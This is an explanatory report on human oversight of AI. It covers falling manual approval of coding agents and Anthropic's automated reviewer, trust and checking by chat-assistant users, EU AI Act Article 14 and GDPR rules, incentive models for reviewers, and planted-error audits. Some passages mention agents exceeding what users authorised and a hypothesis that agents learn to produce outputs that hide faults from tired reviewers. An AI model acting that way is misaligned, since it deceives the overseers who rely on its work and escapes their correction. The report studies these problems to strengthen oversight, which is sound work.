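Anthropic interprets the fall in manual approvals as a change in how users supervise agents, not as evidence of weaker supervision. In its view, new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

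A switch to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. The average interruption rate rose from 5% to 9% as automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions. If each approval mode had a fixed interruption rate and sessions in both modes had equally many turns, the rates would have to be about 1% for manual approval and 21% for automatic approval. A gap that large seems implausible, so experienced users probably also interrupt more for other reasons.

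Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges this, and also that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Changing the setting does not necessarily mean they have come to trust the agent more.

The figures for 750 sessions also cover only people who kept using the product, while the figures for new users include those who later quit. If people who distrusted the agent stopped using it, automatic approval would be more common among experienced users even if nobody changed their habits. For example, if 20 of every 100 new users always approved automatically and all of them stayed, while 50 of the other 80 left, the share who always approved automatically would double to 40%.

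Those who reached 750 sessions were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 before Anthropic published the figures. A typical user might take years to reach that number, or might never approve actions as freely as they did.

The departure of dissatisfied users is a less convincing explanation for the rise in interruptions. Dissatisfied users would presumably interrupt an agent more, so the rate should fall when they leave. Following a fixed group of users from their first session would show how much each person changed.

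More interruptions do not necessarily mean better protection. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Most commonly, in 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The corrections may include some dangerous actions caught in time, but most interruptions appear to be about getting the work done. A user may also interrupt only after the agent has deleted something that nobody can restore.

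The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures more sceptically, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but do not intervene much more often. The data fit either description. They show that experienced users still supervise the agent, but they do not include the share of harmful actions that users catch. They therefore cannot show whether watching and interrupting stops as many harmful actions as approving each action would.

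Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off, so even attentive users had no prompt at which to catch a bad action in those sessions.

### An automated check as the default

Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default. In this "auto mode", a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. It allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user. The change began in August 2026 with new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. Users can still choose manual approval.

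In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and it did not get worse as sessions went on. The testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed. Asking them to approve every action, in addition to using the check, would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught to 89.6%.

The experiment is a strong argument against routine manual approval by people like these testers, but not against careful review, because it compared the automated check with people who caught very little. When Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check in March, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had authorised. Anthropic wrote then that someone who carefully approved every action might be worse off with the automated check, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

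Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model rated how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would be lower in that mode even if the check prevented nothing.

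Replacing the user with a model also changes who decides what is acceptable. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compared five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent prompts was often an automated reviewer that users could barely control. Claude Code users can add rules about what its automated reviewer must never allow, but such rules help only if they are firm. In Yan's experiment, a third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about under those rules.

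The software developer Simon Willison reports that two members of the Claude Code team told him almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode.

Users in auto mode still have to respond when the agent asks them for a decision. These prompts are rarer and more likely to matter, and the overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues measured suggests that people may pay more attention to a request if they have not just seen it many times. But someone who has barely followed the agent's work may lack the context to judge the request. Bainbridge described this problem in operators who take over from a machine.

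Anthropic could test whether people who answer fewer prompts stay attentive to them. It could occasionally show users a dangerous-looking prompt that runs nothing, as it did with the paid testers, and compare the same users' responses at the start and six months later. These prompts would be mixed in with the real requests that still reach users. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would take about 100 planted prompts in each period. That is far too many for one person who now sees only a few prompts a week, but easy to collect across thousands of users.

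## Trust in chat assistants over weeks and months

A coding agent may stop and ask before it acts, but a chat assistant just answers, and the user decides whether to check. Researchers who follow these users over time have mostly measured how much they trust the AI or follow its advice, and neither measure shows how often they check its answers.

### Trusting, using and checking an answer

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate how much they trust a system. Reliance means acting on an answer, such as sending it to a client or changing one's own estimate to match it. Checking means comparing the answer with other evidence.

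Suppose an analyst asks an assistant to summarise 100 reports a month. In the first month, the analyst rates their trust in the assistant at 4 out of 7, uses 80 of the summaries and checks 40 of those against the original reports. The assistant then invents a quotation, and the analyst lowers the rating to 3. But their workload grows, so by month six they use 95 summaries and check only 10. The analyst would seem more cautious from the trust ratings alone, but their reliance on the assistant has risen, and they now use 85 summaries a month unchecked, up from 40.

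People can also describe their own checking inaccurately. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some participants said they verified an assistant's output completely but accepted its summaries uncritically.

A change in attitude may not change behavior either. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension for two weeks. It used a second AI model to check each answer and flag problems such as overconfidence, flattery and invented facts. Nearly all participants reported greater awareness of possible harms, but the way they used chatbots did not necessarily change visibly. With 45 people, the study could easily have missed a small change.

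### Ratings over days, months and years

Most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, as de Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, instead surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 respondents.

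Respondents' average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then stayed about level at 4.9. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, but respondents' confidence in its data safety fell from 5.9 to 4.9.

The researchers ran no significance tests. Perceived reliability rose 0.8 points from the first wave to the third, with a margin of error of about the same size if the waves are treated as separate groups. People also joined and left between waves. At least 15 of the 36 people in the second wave were new, and the share of students rose from 43% in the first wave to 61% in the second. Because the study compares group averages, it cannot show whether any individual came to trust AI more. It also did not hold the AI systems constant, so higher ratings could have been an accurate response to better tools. The study supports only the claim that ratings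 in this group were higher after the first wave and did not keep climbing.

The survey also relied on people's own reports of whether their AI-assisted answers were correct and whether they could prove it, and did not test how well they checked. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were correct, and respondents' confidence was 34.6 percentage points higher than that. Hümmer and colleagues suggest that future studies give people deliberately faulty AI solutions and see whether they find the errors.

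Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample in *Tailored to you*, but for only five days. They asked 992 people to talk to an assistant about relationships each day, and randomly assigned some of them to a version that used personal information. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent and useful people found the assistant, and how close they felt to it.

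The experiment randomised personalisation but not repeated use, so changing topics or repeated questionnaires could have contributed to the trend. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed a day, which may have removed people who disliked the assistant. Relationship advice rarely has a correct answer that users can look up, so the results may not apply to factual questions.

Trust does not always grow with use. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 16.9% of students reported lower trust in GitHub Copilot after first using it, and 36.6% did so after extended use. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found higher trust among students who used ChatGPT more often, but that could be because people who trust it use it more.

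Short-term trends in trust are also poor predictors of long-term ones. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per exchange on a seven-point scale during a single writing session. At that rate, even someone who started at the bottom of the scale would reach the top after about 54 exchanges.

The users with the longest experience were logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system, not a chat assistant, for several years. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025) interviewed them for *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*. The experts readily described the system's flaws but had still come to trust it. To protect their colleagues' well-being, they also overrode some decisions they knew were correct, so a log of overrides would have understated their trust. Interviews like these rely on memory, and they miss people who left because they could not work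 with the system.

### Why trust falls after an error and recovers

Kahr's group has also studied trust in experiments with series of legal cases. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023), participants estimated prison sentences in 20 criminal cases with AI advice. When the AI was accurate, their stated trust rose over the series and their reliance on its advice did not decline.

In a later experiment, reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people judged 14 legal cases, each before and after seeing the AI's advice. An error by the AI reduced people's stated trust whether it came early or late, but it significantly reduced their reliance on the advice only when it came early. Both trust and reliance recovered.

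Someone who judged the AI purely on its record would react more strongly to an early error than to a late one. If the second answer is wrong, half the answers so far have been wrong, whereas if the first error comes on the thirteenth, the AI has still been right 12 times out of 13. After 14 answers, the record in both cases is one error in 14, so trust lost early should return as correct answers accumulate. Kahr and colleagues similarly suggest that good performance makes people more tolerant of an occasional error. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 364 people in which trust also depended on how serious an error was.

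Outside the laboratory, trust can recover because the user has stopped finding errors. If an assistant gets 5 of 100 answers wrong and the user checks 20 at random, the user will find one error on average. This suggests that about one answer in 20 is wrong, but a user who counts the 80 unchecked answers as correct will think it is one in 100. If the user stops checking altogether, the assistant may appear to make no errors.

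People can also trust an AI too little. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) considers people who lack the knowledge to judge an AI's accuracy. After losing trust, they may not regain it when the AI improves, because they cannot tell that it has.

### How users explain checking less

The 12 regular AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* often chose to check less, for instance when the stakes were low. One said of an assistant, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another, who knowingly skipped checks, called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. But a third said that when really busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking. A reminder to check might help the third person, but the second already knew they were skipping checks.

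The same paper reports an experiment that counted missed faults directly. In a single session, 36 people completed six Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round included one task where the agent's code was correct, one where it failed the supplied tests, and one with a silent defect, a fault the tests did not catch. The researchers told participants the tests covered only basic functions, and showed them their first-round results before the second round.

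Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second, so they got better with practice and feedback. Their confidence was a poor guide to their success. When they missed a silent defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

Most of the misses came after participants had done some further checking. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, participants did more than run the required tests. But their additional tests or questions produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to recognise it. Many had rerun an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. Better programmers found more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

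Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others.

### Checking as a habit

Pyae (2026) argues in *Verification Without Distrust* that checking an assistant's answers can be a habit, like proofreading, that people keep up whether or not they expect a mistake. If people check only out of distrust, however, they should check less as trust grows. Theories that link trust to checking mostly come from settings where a person accepts or rejects a single recommendation and has little chance to verify it first, but a chatbot user can look up a fact or ask a follow-up question within seconds.

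Pyae surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily. About 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it, and 37% agreed that they generally trusted chatbots' answers. The correlation between these two answers was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). One respondent said they usually trusted the chatbot when it had all the necessary data but always checked its response anyway.

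The survey is good evidence against a strong link between trust and checking in this group, but weaker evidence that there is no link. After Pyae removed five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation was −0.12, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and imprecise questions make correlations look weaker. If half the variation in each set of answers reflected real differences between people, a true correlation of −0.3 would appear as about −0.15.

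A one-time survey also cannot show how people change. Careful people may check more than others and trust the assistant more because their checks keep confirming its answers, but each of them could still check less as their own trust grows. These two effects could cancel out across the whole group.

Even if the habit of checking lasts, it may not catch many errors. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly always did some additional checking, but much of it could not have revealed the fault. A researcher who recorded only whether people checked would miss a gradual shift from reading the source to asking the assistant, "Are you sure?"

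### When it pays to stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study repeated dealings between users and AI developers when checking has a cost. A developer either pays extra to make a safe system or makes an unsafe one and risks a penalty. Users can use the system without checking, refuse to use it, or decide based on what their checks reveal. Over time, users and developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

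In the model, trust means checking less often. A trusting user might check the first three rounds and then, if all goes well, a quarter of the rest. Over ten rounds with a safe developer, this user averages 4.75 checks instead of ten. This definition excludes someone who trusts an assistant but checks every answer out of habit.

The table shows average payoffs per round over ten rounds, calculated from the paper's formulas with the values from one of the simulations. A user gains 4 from a safe system, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and loses 0.5 with each check. A developer gains 4 when someone uses its system, loses 0.5 by making it safe and faces a penalty of only 0.1 if it is unsafe.

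| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Developer's payoff, safe system | Developer's payoff, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use without checking | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Check every round | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check at first, then occasionally | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

When systems are safe, users who never check do best. But a developer earns more from those users by making an unsafe system. Users who check stop using an unsafe system after the first round, so the developer earns little from them. If everyone uses one of the three strategies in the table, making an unsafe system becomes more profitable once about 89% of users never check. The remaining 11% do all the checking that protects everyone else, so each has a reason to stop checking.

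Bashir and colleagues find three possible long-run outcomes: users widely adopt safe systems, widely adopt unsafe ones, or refuse to use AI while developers keep making unsafe systems. Widespread use of safe systems is stable when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. With the weak penalty used in the table, the outcome depends on the cost of checking. When this cost is low, users keep checking and developers stay safe. At a cost of 0.5, checking and safety rise and fall in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers switch to unsafe systems, and users then abandon AI.

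In the model, sensible individual choices can leave too few people checking. The model does not predict how quickly real users will stop checking, because it assumes that users never get tired or careless and that their checks always reveal an unsafe system. Making answers easier to verify, for example by linking each claim to its source, gives users more reason to keep checking. This policy lesson depends less on those assumptions.

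### A new model behind the same interface

Each developer in the model is either safe or unsafe throughout its dealings with a given user, so checking at the start is enough to expose an unsafe one. But a real chat assistant can change after its user stops checking. The company may replace the underlying AI model while keeping the same name and chat window, so the user's past experience is partly with a different system.

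A new model can be better on average but worse at something a particular user needs. Suppose the old model almost never made mistakes about tax rules, the new one gets 5% of such questions wrong, and the user now checks one answer in 20. One answer in 400 will be both wrong and checked. At ten such questions a day, the user will take 40 days on average to find the first error, and will have received about 19 other wrong answers by then.

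Frequent changes also make it harder to learn what a system is good at. The logistics experts interviewed by Kahr and colleagues had years of experience, but inconsistencies and repeated attempts to improve the planning system disrupted their growing trust. The changes made the system harder to understand and control. Users can reasonably trust a system somewhat less after an update, even if the new version is better, because they have less evidence about it.

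Users could test an assistant after each update with questions whose answers they already know. A test of 20 questions would have an 88% chance of catching at least one error if the new model got 10% of such questions wrong, but only a 33% chance if it got 2% wrong. A short test is therefore more likely to reveal a serious deterioration than a slight one. Users would also need to know when the model had changed.

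## Oversight schemes that assume steady attention

The EU's AI Act and data-protection law, and AI companies' own working practices, all rely on people to stop faulty outputs. None of them explicitly requires anyone to measure what share of those outputs reviewers catch once a system is in use. That share could therefore fall by half without an organisation having any record of it.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

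Article 14 of the AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. The table paraphrases the current text from the European Commission's *Article 14*.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. |
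| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse. |
| 3 | Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer. |
| 4(a) | Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions. |
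| 4(b) | Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system automatically or too much. |
| 4(c) | Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. |
| 4(d) | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system. |
| 4(e) | Overseers must be able to interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button. |
| 5 | For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. |

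Nearly all of these requirements concern what overseers are able to do. An overseer who has the training, the override and the stop button could still meet those requirements after they had stopped reading the outputs.

Paragraph 4(b) is the only one that mentions over-reliance, and it calls only for awareness, which is a weak remedy. Urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention did not stop their performance from declining, and wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Some chatbot users knowingly skipped checks.

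The two-person rule in paragraph 5 provides more protection, but it also depends on steady attention. If each reviewer independently catches 80% of wrong matches, 4% get past both. If each catches only 40%, 36% get past both, so tripling the errors each reviewer misses multiplies the errors the pair misses by nine. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that two checks would be disproportionate.

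The best legal argument for measuring the catch rate rests on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. A regulator could reasonably say that people who miss most of a system's faults do not oversee it effectively. But the article sets no minimum catch rate and describes no test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle a requirement like this. An inspector can check a stop button in an afternoon, but to find out whether reviewers still notice faults, the inspector has to measure repeatedly how many known errors they catch.

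### Start dates and unfinished standards

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. Coding agents and chat assistants are not on either list as such, so the article still won't cover many of the people who review AI outputs.

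Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the same regulation, providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff are sufficiently AI-literate, but must take measures to support AI literacy.

Other parts of the Act do not clearly fill the gap. VDE, a German engineering association, says deployers' oversight tasks include following the provider's instructions, carrying out the oversight measures and suspending the system if it malfunctions. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after they sell it, but VDE describes the purpose as assessing the system's behaviour and performance. A system can remain 99.5% accurate while its reviewers stop catching its errors. The European Commission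 must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, and could use the template to ask for the share of errors that reviewers catch.

Technical standards could also add a test. A company that follows one of the Act's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems was ready, and it covers quality management. The draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias". Public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. A test before sale could show whether a new user follows wrong advice. To detect a decline, deployers would have to repeat the test with the same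 reviewers after months of use.

### Data protection and token review

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person (Article 22). The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, explains that an organisation cannot escape this rule with a token human review. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

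The GDPR does not require a measured catch rate either, nor does the EU's rule that qualified staff must supervise complaints about content moderation. But a decline in review could matter more under the GDPR than under Article 14, because the GDPR's test is whether a person really took part in the decision. Suppose a loan officer examines every refusal an AI system recommends in January, but by June confirms them all unread. The officer still has the same powers and uses the same screen, but the June refusals could count as solely automated, and the bank could be breaking the rule without knowing it.

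The EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions as overly optimistic, and warns that relying on them uncritically can lead to flawed oversight and harm people. The paper explicitly offers no legal interpretation, so it does not oblige anyone to test their reviewers.

### Human approval inside AI companies

AI companies also rely on people to approve the work that AI does on their next models. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings, called for AI to be unable to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and take part. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless when people don't understand what they are approving, so a company that only collects approvals does not meet that standard.

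Anthropic has reported that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, which on Anthropic's scale means that Claude completes most of a task while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the outputs. A person can follow this practice without understanding what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One researcher's remark does not show how common this habit is, but Selsam also wrote that other researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work done by models.

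Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how often staff intervene in agents' work. These figures have the same weakness as approval rates, since they can change for good or bad reasons. Neither company has said what figure would make it slow down. Both have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand AI-written work or catch errors in it, which those evaluators would be well placed to do.

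### What a falling catch rate looks like in the logs

A simple model shows how much a decline can matter and how little of it the approval rate reveals:

faults missed = outputs × error prevalence × (1 − catch rate)

The table applies it to 10,000 outputs a month, assuming that reviewers never reject a good output. The original system produces faulty outputs 0.5% of the time, and the improved system 0.2%.

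| Reviewers and system | Faulty outputs | Catch rate | Faults missed | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers, original system | 50 | 80% | 10 | 99.60% |
| Worse reviewers, original system | 50 | 40% | 30 | 99.80% |
| Careful reviewers, improved system | 20 | 80% | 4 | 99.84% |
| Worse reviewers, improved system | 20 | 40% | 12 | 99.92% |

If the reviewers' catch rate halves while the system stays the same, missed faults triple from 10 to 30, but the approval rate rises by only a fifth of a percentage point. If the reviewers stay careful and the system improves, missed faults fall from 10 to 4 and the approval rate rises by slightly more. The two cases differ by four rejections a month, which is well within ordinary chance variation.

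Wrong rejections make the decline even harder to see in the approval rate. If reviewers reject 1% of good outputs, a drop in that figure to 0.8% changes the approval rate as much as halving the catch rate does. Planted errors are far more informative, and about 20 in each period would usually be enough to detect a halved catch rate.

In the bottom row, a better system mostly makes up for worse reviewers. Prevalence falls by 60%, and missed faults rise only from 10 to 12. If prevalence had fallen by two-thirds, missed faults would have stayed at 10. This trade may be acceptable for routine faults, especially if the reviewers now spend their time on something more useful.

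But the total number of missed faults can stay almost the same while reviewers miss more of the severe ones. Suppose one of the original 50 faults each month is severe and does $500,000 of damage if missed, while each of the others does $500. With careful reviewers, the expected loss is about $105,000 a month. Then suppose the improvement removes 30 routine faults but leaves the severe one, and the catch rate halves for both kinds. The number of missed faults barely increases, but reviewers now miss the severe fault in three months out of five instead of one in five, and the expected loss rises to about $306,000 a month.

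An improved system might also produce fewer severe faults, but that is hard to confirm. If the old rate was one in 10,000 outputs, an organisation would need about 60,000 outputs without a severe fault to be 95% confident that the rate had at least halved. That is six months of work in this example, and it assumes that somebody would recognise a severe fault. Reviewers may also stay alert to severe faults while they relax about minor ones, as many users of coding agents say they do. If reviewers still caught 80% of severe faults, the expected loss would hardly change. An organisation therefore needs to measure the catch rate separately for the faults it most fears.

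### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

If reviewers check less because checking is tedious, an employer could pay them to be careful. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school showed in 2025 that paying for careful review becomes more expensive as AI gets better, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

In the basic model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The reviewer can check the output at some cost in effort, or submit it unread. The employer cannot see the effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final output is correct. Checking makes a difference to the bonus only when the AI is wrong, so the reviewer will check only if

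bonus × p × catch rate ≥ cost of checking

Suppose a careful check takes effort that the reviewer values at 50 cents and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a bonus of $6.25 for each correct final output is enough to make checking worthwhile. The bonus must rise to $62.50 at an error rate of 1% and to $625 at 0.1%. The employer pays it on almost every output, because almost every output is correct whether or not anyone checked it.

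At an error rate of 0.1%, checking prevents one missed fault per 1,250 outputs. If the only cost is the reviewer's effort, checking is worthwhile when a missed fault does more than $625 of damage. But if the employer has to pay $625 per output to get that check, it is worthwhile only when a missed fault does more than about $780,000 of damage. When the damage falls between those two amounts, review is worth the effort it takes, but the employer would be better off without it.

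In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that under any payment rule that depends only on the accuracy of finished work, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. When the bonus is a fixed amount per correct output and reviewers do not mind risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate rules, such as rewards for overall accuracy or for agreement with other reviewers, may slow this growth.

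Their solution is to plant errors at a fixed rate and pay a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. If 2% of outputs contain a planted error, the reviewer in the example needs $31.25 per catch. The employer then pays an average of 50 cents per output, however reliable the AI becomes. This works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from ordinary outputs. A bounty for catching real errors would also cost an average of 50 cents per output, but at an error rate of 0.1% the reviewer would earn $625 only once every 1,250 outputs on average, and many people would reasonably give up before then.

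According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research, a rational company might respond to the paradox by adopting AI more slowly, by doing without human review and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the weak ones. This would also help with the missed-fault problem, because errors would be common in the output people review.

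The reviewers in these models care only about money and effort. Real reviewers may also care about patients, professional pride or keeping their jobs. Pay alone would be a poor explanation for why mammogram readers keep finding cancers that only about 1% of women have. The models are more persuasive for people who work quickly through low-paid tasks and never learn what became of the errors they missed. They also explain how checking could decline without habituation, because a reviewer with unchanged attention and skill would check less once errors became rare.

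### Holding reviewers to account

Accountability could motivate reviewers more cheaply than bonuses. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found that people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify automated advice and showed less automation bias. The finding is about feeling accountable, so putting a reviewer's name on a form may not have the same effect. It also doesn't establish whether the extra care would last for months.

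People with professional responsibility for a task can also rely too much on automation. The World Economic Forum article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Their error rate was around 55% in scenarios where the information they needed was available.

The effect also depends on what reviewers are accountable for. The content moderators in India were accountable for speed as well as accuracy, and two of the radiologists who tested an aneurysm detector felt legally obliged to follow up findings they doubted. If reviewers expect more blame for overruling the AI than for agreeing with it, greater accountability could make automation bias worse.

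Accountability also requires someone to discover the mistakes. In the missed-fault example, a reviewer whose misses rise from 10 to 30 a month faces no consequences if nobody checks for missed faults. When one of those faults does serious damage, the reviewer may be blamed for a workload or design that made careful review impossible. Bodkin and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

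### Designing work around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and deployers should provide the conditions for good oversight instead of leaving the whole burden on the user. They propose six kinds of support for people who oversee AI agents, but they have not tested all six together.

Developers could add deliberate friction. An agent might ask users to record their own view before they see its recommendation, or let them choose whether to see it at all. Before a risky step, it might ask what evidence would change their mind. There is some reason to doubt that recording a view first would help, since physicians in the heart-sound experiment who judged first were no better at resisting a failing AI. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce over-reliance.

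Better design could reduce the number of decisions that need a person. Developers can set limits within which an agent may act alone, use software to check whatever requires no judgement, and group related actions so the user can assess them together.

Employers could also monitor the reviewers. Warning signs would include review times that don't increase with the complexity of the work, fewer disagreements with the agent and fewer requests for more information when stakes rise. Any of these could also result from a better agent or a more skilled reviewer. Planting errors is a more direct test, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will still miss one in five, so acting on every miss would often interrupt good reviewers.

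Monitoring is also a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and an employer could use the data to judge or dismiss reviewers. Reviewers who know that their scores matter may also try to improve their scores instead of their reviews. For example, if they know that the employer tracks reading time, they can leave an output open while doing something else.

Training and scheduling are two more kinds of support. Reviewers would regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn which errors to expect and practise noticing when their attention slips. Employers would enforce breaks, rotate tasks and divide long-running oversight among several people. Regular practice without AI directly addresses lost skill, but evidence from baggage screeners suggests that breaks may improve reviewers' comfort more than the share of errors they catch.

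The last kind, role design, may be the most useful, because it addresses pressures that exist from the first day. A company would choose overseers who know the subject, separate them from people who gain from an approval, and drop output targets that discourage careful reading. Content moderators with 19 seconds per item need more time before a reminder or a training course can help them much. For code, separating the roles would mean that the developer who gave an agent its task could not be the only person to approve the result.

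Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make the AI worse. Developers often train and evaluate systems using people's reactions, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve outputs that are confident and easy to skim, training may reward agents for producing more of them. Faults would then become harder to see while reviewers looked less closely. This hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the whole loop at work. As a safeguard, Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality before using them for training.

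One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. People also need feedback to adapt. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after seeing their first results, but people who never learn what they missed have little basis for adapting.

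### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing comprehension directly through audits. Independent experts choose a piece of AI research work, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. The audit resembles an oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. Those being questioned get short notice, so they cannot easily cram, and they may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

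At least one person on the team must be able to answer adequately for each important aspect of the work. The auditors expect a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and familiarity with the results. They do not expect anyone to explain what happens inside a neural network, since no one in the industry fully can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. If failures recur, the company could withdraw earlier releases. It must not punish individuals for a poor result.

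If the auditors choose work at random and failures are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

The table gives the number of audits needed.

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance of finding a failure | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

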